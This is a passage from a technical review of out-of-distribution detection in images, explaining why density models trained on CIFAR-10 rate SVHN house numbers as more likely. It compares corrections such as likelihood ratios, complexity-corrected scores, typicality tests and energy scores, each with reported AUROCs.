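Zhang and colleagues showed that a model that fits its data worse can detect OOD images better. They used samples from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution images, so that Glow was a perfect model of their distribution by construction. They then trained a second Glow on 40,000 of the samples, and it fitted held-out samples less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. With CelebA portraits as the OOD set, the perfect model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the second model had 0.98. The second model assigned lower likelihoods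 to both sets, but the drop was larger for the portraits.

### Changing how the data are encoded

A probability density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this dependence makes density an unreliable measure of what is normal, even when the density is known exactly.

For example, suppose that x is a number between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. Recording z = x⁴ instead loses no information, because x can be recovered from z. But the change-of-variables formula divides the density by the slope 4x³, which gives 1/(2x²). The density of z is about 0.62 at the point where x = 0.9 and 50 at the point where x = 0.1, so the order is reversed. If x² were recorded instead, the density would be 1 everywhere,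 and no point would look more anomalous than another.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an invertible change of encoding should not affect whether something counts as an anomaly. They prove that density does not meet this requirement. If the original density is positive everywhere, an encoding that changes only one coordinate can give the points almost any density one chooses. Fixing the overall distribution in advance, for instance as a standard Gaussian, does not help, because in two or more dimensions some re-encoding leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomaly.

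The typicality test has the same problem. After a re-encoding that makes the density uniform, every point has the average log-density and counts as typical.

Another example uses ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all of its 15,625 pixels are very dark, and about one in a thousand is white. The dark shades spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so the dark and white pixels have the same density. Only one particular dark grey has a lower density, so a perfect density model would flag that grey instead of the white pixels a person would pick out as anomalies.

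The ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because re-encoding the images divides both densities by the same factor. Using such a ratio requires specifying the distribution of the anomalies. Ranking by density alone amounts to assuming that this distribution is uniform, as in the optimality proof by Järve and colleagues, but a distribution that is uniform in one encoding is generally not uniform in another.

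These proofs show that density is not guaranteed to detect outliers in general, but they do not explain why it fails on this pair. The reversal appears in ordinary pixel values, which nobody chose to mislead a detector, and a model trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 well using the same pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh also acknowledge that the argument does not apply directly to discrete data. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assigns probabilities to discrete pixel levels, so relabeling the possible images one for one would leave each image's probability unchanged. Yet this model also gave higher probabilities to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the choice of discrete categories is arbitrary, which is true but does not explain the PixelCNN result either.

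### Errors in a small part of image space

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed likelihoods to flaws in the trained models. They argue that we would not expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples we took. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and plain likelihood would separate the two datasets completely. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

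They prove that no score can beat chance against all possible sources of OOD images, so even a perfect model would not detect every kind. For example, moving samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, without changing their distances from the centre, produces an obviously different pattern, but the points' densities under the original Gaussian have the same distribution as before.

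A model trained on CIFAR-10 can give SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images and still generate convincing photographs. Zhang and colleagues imagine a training source of a million equally likely images and a second source of 10,000 different images. A perfect model of the training source gives each of its images a probability of one in a million. A slightly wrong model moves 1% of the total probability to the 10,000 images from the second source. Each of those then has a probability of one in a million, while each training image has 1% less than that.

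The order has reversed, but the average negative log-likelihood on the training source rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If the other source has only 100 images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the order, and the average rises only to 13.8156 nats. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed when measuring held-out likelihood.

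The mechanism requires house numbers to occupy a much smaller part of image space than photographs. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible because many more combinations of pixels produce a textured pattern than a smooth one. For example, at 8 bits per channel, only about 17 million solid-colour images are possible at any given image size.

Glow's figures allow a rough estimate of the total probability that the CIFAR-10 model gives to house numbers. The divergence of at least 0.332 bits per dimension comes to about 1,020 bits per image. If all house numbers are close to this average, their total probability is at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. The model would practically never generate one, although it gives each one a much higher density than a typical photograph.

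This account explains how the reversal is possible, but not why the misplaced density falls on house numbers. Standard training does little to prevent the error. It strongly penalises a model for giving near-zero density to a training image, but putting a tiny amount of probability elsewhere barely increases the loss. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) offers one explanation for where the density falls, which is that flows learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training set.

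### Fewer directions of variation

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives this idea a geometric form. Images from a natural source fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can change slightly while staying within that part. For example, a point on a circle drawn on paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although the paper has two dimensions.

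A mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions illustrates the argument. The first represents the training images and is shaped like a pancake, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The second represents the OOD images and is shaped like a needle, wide in one direction and thin in the other two. If the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.0001 in the thin ones, and only 0.1% of samples come from the needle, the density at the needle's centre is still about ten times that at the pancake's centre.

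The example also suggests why the reversal occurs in only one direction. A model can assign high density to a simpler set of images yet almost never generate from it, because the set has little volume. High density over a more complex set would add up to a large share of the probability, so the model would often generate such images.

Kamkari and colleagues turned this into a detector that flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is small. To estimate the dimension under a flow, they consider how the image changes when its latent code changes slightly in each direction, and count the directions in which the change exceeds a cutoff. These are their AUROCs, with the first set in each pair used for training:

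| Model and score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow, likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion model, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion model, likelihood and dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

The improvement on SVHN is large, but it depends on the cutoff. With two fixed cutoffs, the flow's AUROC was only 0.730 and 0.737. It reached 0.936 when the team chose the cutoff so that the average estimated dimension of the training images matched an estimate from a separate method. Choosing the cutoff this way requires no OOD images.

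The combined detector has two thresholds, so its figures are also not AUROCs in the usual sense. Kamkari and colleagues took the best pair of thresholds at each false-positive rate and measured the area under the resulting curve. Finding the best pair requires knowing which images are OOD, so a user who had to set both thresholds in advance could do worse.

The results fit the geometric explanation but do not rule out others. House numbers may have a lower estimated dimension simply because they are smoother, and a different measure of smoothness might work as well. The estimates are also uncertain. A flow formally gives every image the full 3,072 dimensions, so the estimate depends on which directions one treats as negligible. For diffusion models, the estimates differ greatly from those of established methods. Kamkari and colleagues think the detector still works because it needs only the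 ranking of the estimates.

### Which explanations can be true together

The variance and entropy explanations are compatible. For a Gaussian, a smaller variance means a lower entropy, but entropy also depends on correlations between pixels, which the closed form for Glow omits. Low intrinsic dimension is another way to describe simplicity, and Kamkari and colleagues say that their view partly agrees with the entropy explanation.

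They nevertheless group the entropy explanation with those that assume the two image sources overlap. The identity requires only that the trained model give house numbers a positive density, not that the sources overlap. The measurements show that the model does give them a positive density.

Kamkari and colleagues also reject the claim by Zhang and colleagues that poor model fit causes the reversal. They point out that their models gave generated samples lower likelihoods than OOD images. But the same thing happens in Zhang and colleagues' example with a million images. Almost every sample from the slightly wrong model comes from the training source, and each such image has a lower probability than an image from the other source.

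Generated samples also mostly had lower likelihoods than the real in-distribution images. This suggests a poor fit, because a perfect model would give both the same distribution of likelihoods. The result may not hold for every flow. Zhang and colleagues found that Glow's samples had higher likelihoods than CelebA portraits in 96% of pairs, while Kamkari and colleagues list the same comparison among their reversed cases. Differences in the models and in how the portraits were cropped may explain the disagreement.

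The two groups nearly agree on the main point. Kamkari and colleagues accept that a good model can be badly wrong in a region of small volume, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by estimation error.

The explanations conflict over the density a perfect model would assign to house numbers. The typical-set explanation requires the true CIFAR-10 density to be high there, while Zhang and colleagues assume it is zero. Le Lan and Dinh assume it is positive everywhere, and their proofs depend on this because no re-encoding can turn a zero density into a positive one. They argue that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set would make the densities positive everywhere.

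That reply makes their assumption possible, but it does not make a high density at house numbers likely. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one pixel level, and a house number differs from a photograph by 20 levels in every color channel of every pixel. Then the density the noisy photograph contributes at the house number is lower than its peak by a factor of e to the power of about 614,000.

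The estimation error that Zhang and colleagues describe could persist even as density models improve. In their example, the model's likelihood on the training source is already almost perfect, so improving it further need not remove the error. The AUROCs measured on the pair, which have hardly changed since 2018, therefore do not refute their explanation. *Resultant* describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

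## Experiments that change the density model or its score

If a proposed cause of the reversal is right, removing it should bring the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN back above 0.5. Several groups tried this between 2018 and 2020. Most corrected the likelihood after training, and one rebuilt the flow. The reported gains are often large, but they are hard to interpret because SVHN is simpler than CIFAR-10. Any out-of-distribution score that rises for simple images will do well on this pair, whether or not it removes the cause.

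### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, began with a genetics problem, detecting DNA from kinds of bacteria that were missing from the training data. Their model's likelihoods depended heavily on the share of G and C bases in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria. They suspected a similar effect in images. In FashionMNIST, for example, the black pixels around a garment contribute a lot to the likelihood but depend little on what the garment is.

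Their argument splits an image into a background part and a semantic part, which carries the content specific to the training data. If the two are independent, the likelihood is the product of their likelihoods. Nobody can cut a photograph neatly in two, so the team trained a second model to capture the background alone. It has the same architecture as the first, PixelCNN++, and learns from the same images after random values have replaced a fraction μ of their pixel values. The noise damages the objects but leaves the broad statistics mostly intact. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

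$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where p_θ is the ordinary model and p_θ₀ the background model. A low ratio counts as a sign of an OOD image. If both models give the background the same probability, it cancels and only the semantic part remains.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.095 and the likelihood ratio had 0.931, averaged over ten training runs. Penalizing large weights in the background model gave 0.930, which the DUQ paper quotes in its comparison. The reported standard error of 0.032 for the 0.931 implies a large standard deviation between runs, about 0.10.

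Ren and colleagues chose μ from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 by testing which value worked best for detecting greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD. They did not use SVHN for this choice, but a greyscale copy is simpler than the original because its three colour channels are identical. SVHN images are also simpler than CIFAR-10 images, so a setting that works on the copies is likely to suit SVHN too. In their other image experiment, FashionMNIST against MNIST, the OOD set is again the simpler one, and the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. They report no image experiment in which the OOD set is the more complex one. The DNA experiment is a better check because the bacteria do not obviously differ in simplicity, and there the AUROC rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755.

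The method also needs careful tuning. For the FashionMNIST model, nine combinations of μ and the weight penalty gave AUROCs between 0.358 and 0.798 on the images used for tuning. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that no way of perturbing the images worked on every dataset.

### Subtracting the compressed size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested how an image's simplicity affects its likelihood. They averaged images of random pixels within square blocks, then enlarged the results back to 32 by 32 pixels. As the block width increased from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, the images became simpler and their likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily. Their subject matter cannot explain the rise, because none of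 the images depicts anything.

The experiment doesn't isolate complexity, though. Averaging four independent random values cuts their variance to a quarter, so every step also lowered the contrast, and the smaller-variance explanation predicts the same result.

To measure complexity, the team used lossless image compressors such as PNG and FLIF. A simple picture makes a small file. Dividing the file size in bits by 3,072 gives L(x), which has the same unit as the model's bits per dimension, so one can subtract it:

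$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{3072} - L(x)$$

A higher S means that the image looks less familiar. In an invented example, a house number needs 2.1 bits per dimension under the model and compresses to 960 bytes. That is 7,680 bits, or 2.5 per dimension, so S is −0.4. A photograph needs 3.2 bits per dimension and compresses to 1,536 bytes, or 4.0 per dimension, so S is −0.8. The photograph looks less familiar under the raw likelihood, but the corrected score reverses the order because the model improves on the compressor by less for the house number.

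A compressor that encodes an image in n bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so it acts as a density model that was not trained on CIFAR-10. The corrected score is therefore another likelihood ratio between two models. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets both the background model and the compressor as substitutes for the unknown distribution of OOD images. Choosing a correction then means guessing what the OOD images will look like. A compressor is a good guess for SVHN because it gives high probability to simple images, such as those in SVHN.

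These are the AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues report for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD images | Compressed size alone | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
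| TinyImageNet | 0.548 | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, test | – | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

Compressed size alone puts SVHN and CIFAR-10 in almost exactly the same wrong order as the two trained models do, which is strong evidence that the models' likelihoods on this pair mostly reflect image complexity. Across all the image sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, but these sets include plain colours and random noise, and such extremes would inflate any correlation.

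The same column is a problem for anyone who takes 0.950 as a sign of good detection. Changing the sign of an AUROC of 0.077 gives 0.923. A detector that flagged the images with the smallest files, and contained no model of CIFAR-10 at all, would do about as well on SVHN as the corrected PixelCNN++. (The table of compressed sizes is labelled PNG, but its corrected scores match the ones listed elsewhere for FLIF, so the comparison is approximate.)

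On other datasets, the correction does more than detect simple images. Neither file size nor raw likelihood separates traffic signs or celebrity portraits well from CIFAR-10, whether one treats high or low values as the mark of an outlier, but Glow's corrected score reaches 0.931 for traffic signs and 0.863 for celebrity portraits.

TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, is the only set of natural images in the table that is harder to compress than CIFAR-10. On this set, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589 with PixelCNN++ and raised it from 0.663 to 0.716 with Glow. Glow's gain may have little to do with OOD images, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images, not its test images, as the in-distribution set. In the last row, Glow's corrected score partly separates CIFAR-10's test images from its training images, and the correction raises this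 AUROC by 0.054, about as much as for TinyImageNet.

For models trained on FashionMNIST, the corrected score detected the more complex SVHN and CIFAR-10 images as OOD with AUROCs of at least 0.998. But this was an easy task, because FashionMNIST is greyscale and the other two datasets are in colour.

The formula has no constant to tune, and the team did not fit anything to OOD images. Someone still has to pick a compressor, and with Glow on SVHN the AUROC was 0.787 using PNG, 0.950 using FLIF and 0.974 using JPEG2000. JPEG2000 would be a poor choice in general, since it gave only 0.493 for a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. FLIF almost always produced the smallest files, a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on OOD results.

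*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extended the idea to diffusion models. It found that an image's complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood bound that comes from the low-noise steps, and it proposed a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio. The dimension-based detector by Kamkari and colleagues also corrects for simplicity, and it still worked when the OOD set was CIFAR-10, the more complex of the two datasets.

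### Penalising disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues treated the high likelihoods as a possible estimation error. If they are an accident of training, separately trained models should disagree about them. The team trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and computed the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

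The criterion uses the mean and variance across the five models, and a low value marks an image as OOD. It raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 1.00. It also raised the AUROC on OOD images that were not simple, from 0.938 to 0.956 on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA.

The result puzzled the researchers who found it, because in their toy experiment with ensembles of Gaussians, WAIC fell steadily with distance from the origin, just as likelihood does. WAIC should therefore miss SVHN images if they lie in a high-density region outside the typical set.

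Two other groups did not get the same result. Ren and colleagues applied the criterion to five PixelCNN++ models and obtained an AUROC of 0.146, barely above the raw likelihood's 0.095. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports a failed replication with five Glow models, in which SVHN's scores overlapped with or exceeded CIFAR-10's. The replication used a different optimiser and no early stopping, but the team found that neither difference affected the result.

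The size of the two terms may explain why the outcome was so unstable. Nalisnick and colleagues measured an average log-likelihood about 2,290 nats per image higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. Because the criterion squares the disagreement between models, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN would cancel that advantage if the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10. Spread over 3,072 values, 48 nats is about 0.02 bits per dimension, and small differences in training could produce or remove a disagreement of that size. Dividing the log-likelihoods by 3,072 before computing the variance would also make the variance term almost vanish. Neither replication establishes which of these causes, if either, was responsible, and the perfect score is weak evidence that density models generally disagree about SVHN.

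### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, which flags likelihoods far from the average in either direction, judges a batch of M images at once, with the statistic

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|$$

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, the team repeatedly drew batches of M held-out CIFAR-10 images and took the value that 99% of them stayed below.

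With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Batches help because the average likelihood of ten independent images varies about a third as much as the likelihood of a single image, while the gap between the two datasets' averages stays the same. With enough images, even a slight difference in average likelihood is therefore easy to detect.

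That advantage depends on every image in the batch coming from the same source. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* describes this assumption as unrealistic for most applications. A system that receives one house number among ordinary photographs has to judge that image by itself.

Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided score on single images. On SVHN its AUROC was 0.845 with Glow and 0.832 with PixelCNN++, against 0.083 for the raw likelihood. Flagging only high likelihoods would have given 0.917, but choosing that direction requires knowing that the OOD images are simple. The two-sided score doesn't require this knowledge, but with Glow it lowered the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.458 on CelebA and from 0.663 to 0.585 on the more complex TinyImageNet. Their comparison of published methods also lists an AUROC of 0.420 for the typicality test on SVHN. That number is the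 share of SVHN pairs flagged at the fixed threshold, so it should not be compared with the other methods' AUROCs.

The typicality test also worked on batches of more complex images. It flagged 64% of pairs of ImageNet photographs and all batches of ten. It did badly on CIFAR-100, where it flagged only about 20% of batches even with 150 images per batch. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the CelebA portraits, so no test based on those likelihoods alone could tell the two datasets apart, whatever the batch size.

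The team first estimated Ĥ from images generated by the model, then switched to the training images because this improved OOD detection. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, the switch raised the share of SVHN pairs flagged from 29% to 78%.

Choi and colleagues had tested a related idea in Glow's latent space. They scored each image by how much its latent code's distance from the origin differed from the typical value of about 55 units. The AUROC was 0.744 on SVHN but only 0.123 on the shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the score moved the reversal from SVHN to ImageNet.

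### How coupling layers predict pixels

The corrections don't change the density model. Kirichenko and colleagues instead examined the model's internal workings to find out how a flow can give a high likelihood to images unlike any in its training set. Their own models had this problem too, with AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN of 0.060 for RealNVP and 0.055 for Glow.

With b again for the half of the input that a coupling layer copies and a for the half it changes, one can rewrite the layer as

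$$a' = e^{s(b)} \odot (a - m(b)), \qquad m(b) = -e^{-s(b)} \odot t(b)$$

which makes m(b) look like a prediction of a from b. Training favours large scales, because the sum of the entries of s(b) adds directly to the log-likelihood. It also favours outputs near zero, where the latent Gaussian is densest. A layer can have both only if m(b) is close to a.

If the predictions are typically off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the errors by 10 and still produce outputs of about 1, which adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the log-likelihood for each value. If they are off by only 0.01, the layer can multiply the errors by 100 and add 6.6 bits. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when half of its values are easy to predict from the other half.

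Some RealNVP layers split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel to be predicted has neighbours in the half that stays fixed. Other RealNVP layers, and those in Glow, rearrange every two-by-two block of pixels into separate channels and then split the channels, which also leaves neighbours available. The easiest way to predict a pixel from its neighbours is to assume a similar colour, which works in almost any natural image. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST and displayed its predictions for handwritten digits, which it had not been trained on. These predictions were about as accurate as those for clothes. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour.

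This gives a mechanism for the link between simplicity and likelihood that Serrà and colleagues measured. House numbers contain large smooth areas, so a flow that has learned to predict neighbouring pixels in photographs of animals and vehicles can predict SVHN's pixels even better. This may also explain why the constant-volume Glow, which has no scales, still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. In that model, accurate predictions make the outputs smaller, which raises the latent term.

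Kirichenko and colleagues found another mechanism by replacing the checkerboard split with a split into top and bottom halves. Neighbouring pixels are then mostly unavailable for prediction, and the top of an unfamiliar digit cannot be inferred from its bottom. The first layer predicted badly, but the second and third layers reconstructed the missing halves of handwritten digits almost perfectly, although the training set contained only images of clothes. The first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. The team calls this coupling layer co-adaptation and suspects that it also happens with the standard splits, where it is harder to see.

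The team showed that a lack of capacity is not the obstacle by training a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, which separated the two clearly. The experiment tested what the architecture can represent. It did not produce a usable detector, because the model trained on the OOD set itself and CelebA's likelihoods remained similar to CIFAR-10's.

Ordinary training doesn't reward a flow for separating training images from OOD images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite list of OOD images, another density has the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the OOD images. The construction keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability into tiny balls around the OOD images. The training objective has the same value for both densities, so the architecture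 and the training procedure determine which kind of solution a flow reaches.

### Changing the layers or their input

If predicting pixels from their neighbours causes the reversal, making that prediction harder should weaken the reversal. Kirichenko and colleagues made two changes to RealNVP. The first divides the image into quadrants and predicts each quadrant from the previous one, so a pixel's neighbours are mostly unavailable, and encoded information about them has to pass through several layers before it can help the prediction. The second adds a bottleneck to the networks inside the coupling layers, limiting them to a few dozen numbers, which is too few to copy the input.

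Both changes moved the likelihoods in the predicted direction. In models trained on FashionMNIST, either change alone gave the clothes a higher average likelihood than the handwritten digits. In models trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of the portraits rose close to that of the house numbers but stayed slightly below it. The team did not try either change on models trained on CIFAR-10, so the effect on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is unknown. These experiments are still better evidence about the cause than the score corrections, because they change the suspected mechanism and contain no term that raises the score of simple images.

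The largest improvement came from giving the flow different input. The team passed every image through an EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features instead of the pixels. These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Input to RealNVP | SVHN as OOD | CelebA as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.060 | 0.560 |
| EfficientNet features | 0.733 | 0.9999 |

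With features as input, similar colours in neighbouring pixels no longer raise the flow's likelihood, and CIFAR-10 correctly scores higher than SVHN. The smaller number of dimensions probably doesn't explain the change, since the features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half of the images' 3,072. However, the features carry a great deal of outside information because they were learned from ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs, including many of animals and vehicles. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pixel-level regularities cause the reversal, but it doesn't show that a density model could learn better features from CIFAR-10 alone.

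SVHN also remained by far the harder of the two OOD sets, and 0.733 is well below the complexity correction's result with a file compressor. In 2025, Ding and colleagues also ranked the datasets correctly by modeling the density of a CIFAR-10 classifier's features. This method can detect a house number only if its features differ from those of the training photographs.

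## Softmax classifiers and ensembles on the pair

An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is usually more confident on CIFAR-10 images than on SVHN images, but the scores overlap substantially. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports an AUROC of 0.850 on SVHN. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.899, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.919. The three teams used different networks, so the differences are weak evidence of progress.

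In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, the network's highest class probability averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN images. A threshold on this probability that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the SVHN images. The two sets overlap because the network is highly confident on some SVHN images and has low confidence on some CIFAR-10 images.

### The overall level of the logits

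Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so two images with very different logits can get the same confidence. Suppose one image has a logit of 4 for "frog" and 0 for the other nine classes. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the probability of "frog" is 54.6/(54.6 + 9), or 0.86. Another image has a logit of 14 for "frog" and 10 for the other nine. The differences are the same, so the probability is again 0.86. If large logits indicate a familiar image, the softmax removes that information.

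The energy score keeps it. The energy of an image is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{z_k}$$

The energies of the two images are −4.15 and −14.15. Higher energy suggests that an image is OOD, so the image with the smaller logits appears more likely to be OOD. Liu and colleagues proposed this score for classifiers that are already trained, since it needs no change to the network. It remains in use, and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes energy-based models as effective OOD detectors.

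Taking the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability shows how the two scores are related:

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} + E(x)$$

For familiar images, the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two terms cancel. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a real network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number nearly equal maximum probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

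Over the full test sets, the energy score's benefit is less clear. With CIFAR-10 as the positive set, it reduced the FPR95 on SVHN from 48.5% to 35.6%, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910. At some other thresholds, then, more SVHN images must pass as CIFAR-10 with the energy score than with the softmax score. Averaged over six OOD sets, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919.

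Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the images, because training lowers the energy of the correct label. But the gradient they derive raises the energies of the other labels by the same total amount. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all ten logits of an image doesn't change the loss, even if a different number is used for each image. The energies could therefore take any values. The loss doesn't guarantee that house numbers have smaller logits than photographs, and if they do, it is because of how trained networks happen to compute their logits.

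The comparison with other models also gives little support to the density interpretation. JEM, a classifier that is also trained as a density model of the images, had an AUROC of 0.67 on the pair when scored by likelihood and 0.89 when scored by softmax. An ordinary classifier that was not trained as a density model reached 0.91 when scored by energy.

### Photographs that are hard to classify

A good classifier should give high uncertainty scores to some CIFAR-10 photographs, such as those of cats and dogs that look alike at 32×32 pixels. These photographs will therefore rank among the SVHN house numbers.

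If 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images are ambiguous and have the same distribution of uncertainty scores as the SVHN images, while the other 90% score below every SVHN image, the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. It falls short of 1 even though the detector ranks every clear CIFAR-10 image correctly and its uncertainty about the ambiguous ones is justified.

The choice of score matters here too. Suppose a blurred pet has a logit of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. Its maximum softmax probability is 0.73, compared with 0.86 for the house number with one logit of 4 and nine of 0, so the pet ranks as less certain. Ranking by energy reverses the order, because the pet's energy is −10.31 and the house number's is higher, at −4.15.

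The energy ranks images better for OOD detection, but it could be the worse score for deciding which predictions to trust, because it rates the pet as very familiar and doesn't measure how close cat and dog are to a tie. A network with an accuracy of 94% mislabels about 600 of the 10,000 test images, and a system that held back only high-energy images might let many of those errors through. A score can therefore reach a higher AUROC on the pair by ignoring a kind of uncertainty that the user cares about.

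### Confidence far from the training data

Papers on this test often cite a theorem by Hein and colleagues as a reason not to trust softmax confidence. The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

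Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it eventually stays in one. Within that region, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing logit eventually exceeds the others by an ever larger margin.

Suppose the top logit grows as 0.3α and the other nine as 0.2α. At α = 10, the lead is 1 and the top probability is 0.23. At α = 100, the lead is 10 and the probability is 0.9996. By the theorem, confidence approaches 1 along almost every such line, under a mild condition that rules out two classes with identical growth. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't prevent this, because a larger α offsets the division.

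SVHN images don't lie far out along such a line. Their pixel values are between 0 and 255, like CIFAR-10's, and they vary less around the average image. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires an unbounded space, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes the same limit.

They also tested the construction on their CIFAR-10 network. Starting from images of uniform noise, they increased the multiplier α until the network was 99.9% confident, and the median α was 8.1. Most of the resulting values were far outside the range of an image. When they clipped the values to that range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, so it can be highly confident on meaningless images even within the permitted range. But multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping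 it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which produces a mostly white image with coloured specks that looks like neither a house number nor a CIFAR-10 object. The mean confidence on SVHN is 0.800, well below the theorem's limit.

### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starts, whose predicted probabilities are averaged. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and measured these AUROCs on the pair:

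| Networks | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.926 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.941 | – |
| 15 | 0.942 | – |

Averaging helps when the networks are confident but disagree, because the averaged prediction then has higher entropy than the individual predictions. The networks agree on a clear photograph of a ship because they were all trained on labeled ships, so the entropy of the average stays low. They were not trained on house numbers, so they can disagree about them, which raises the entropy of the average.

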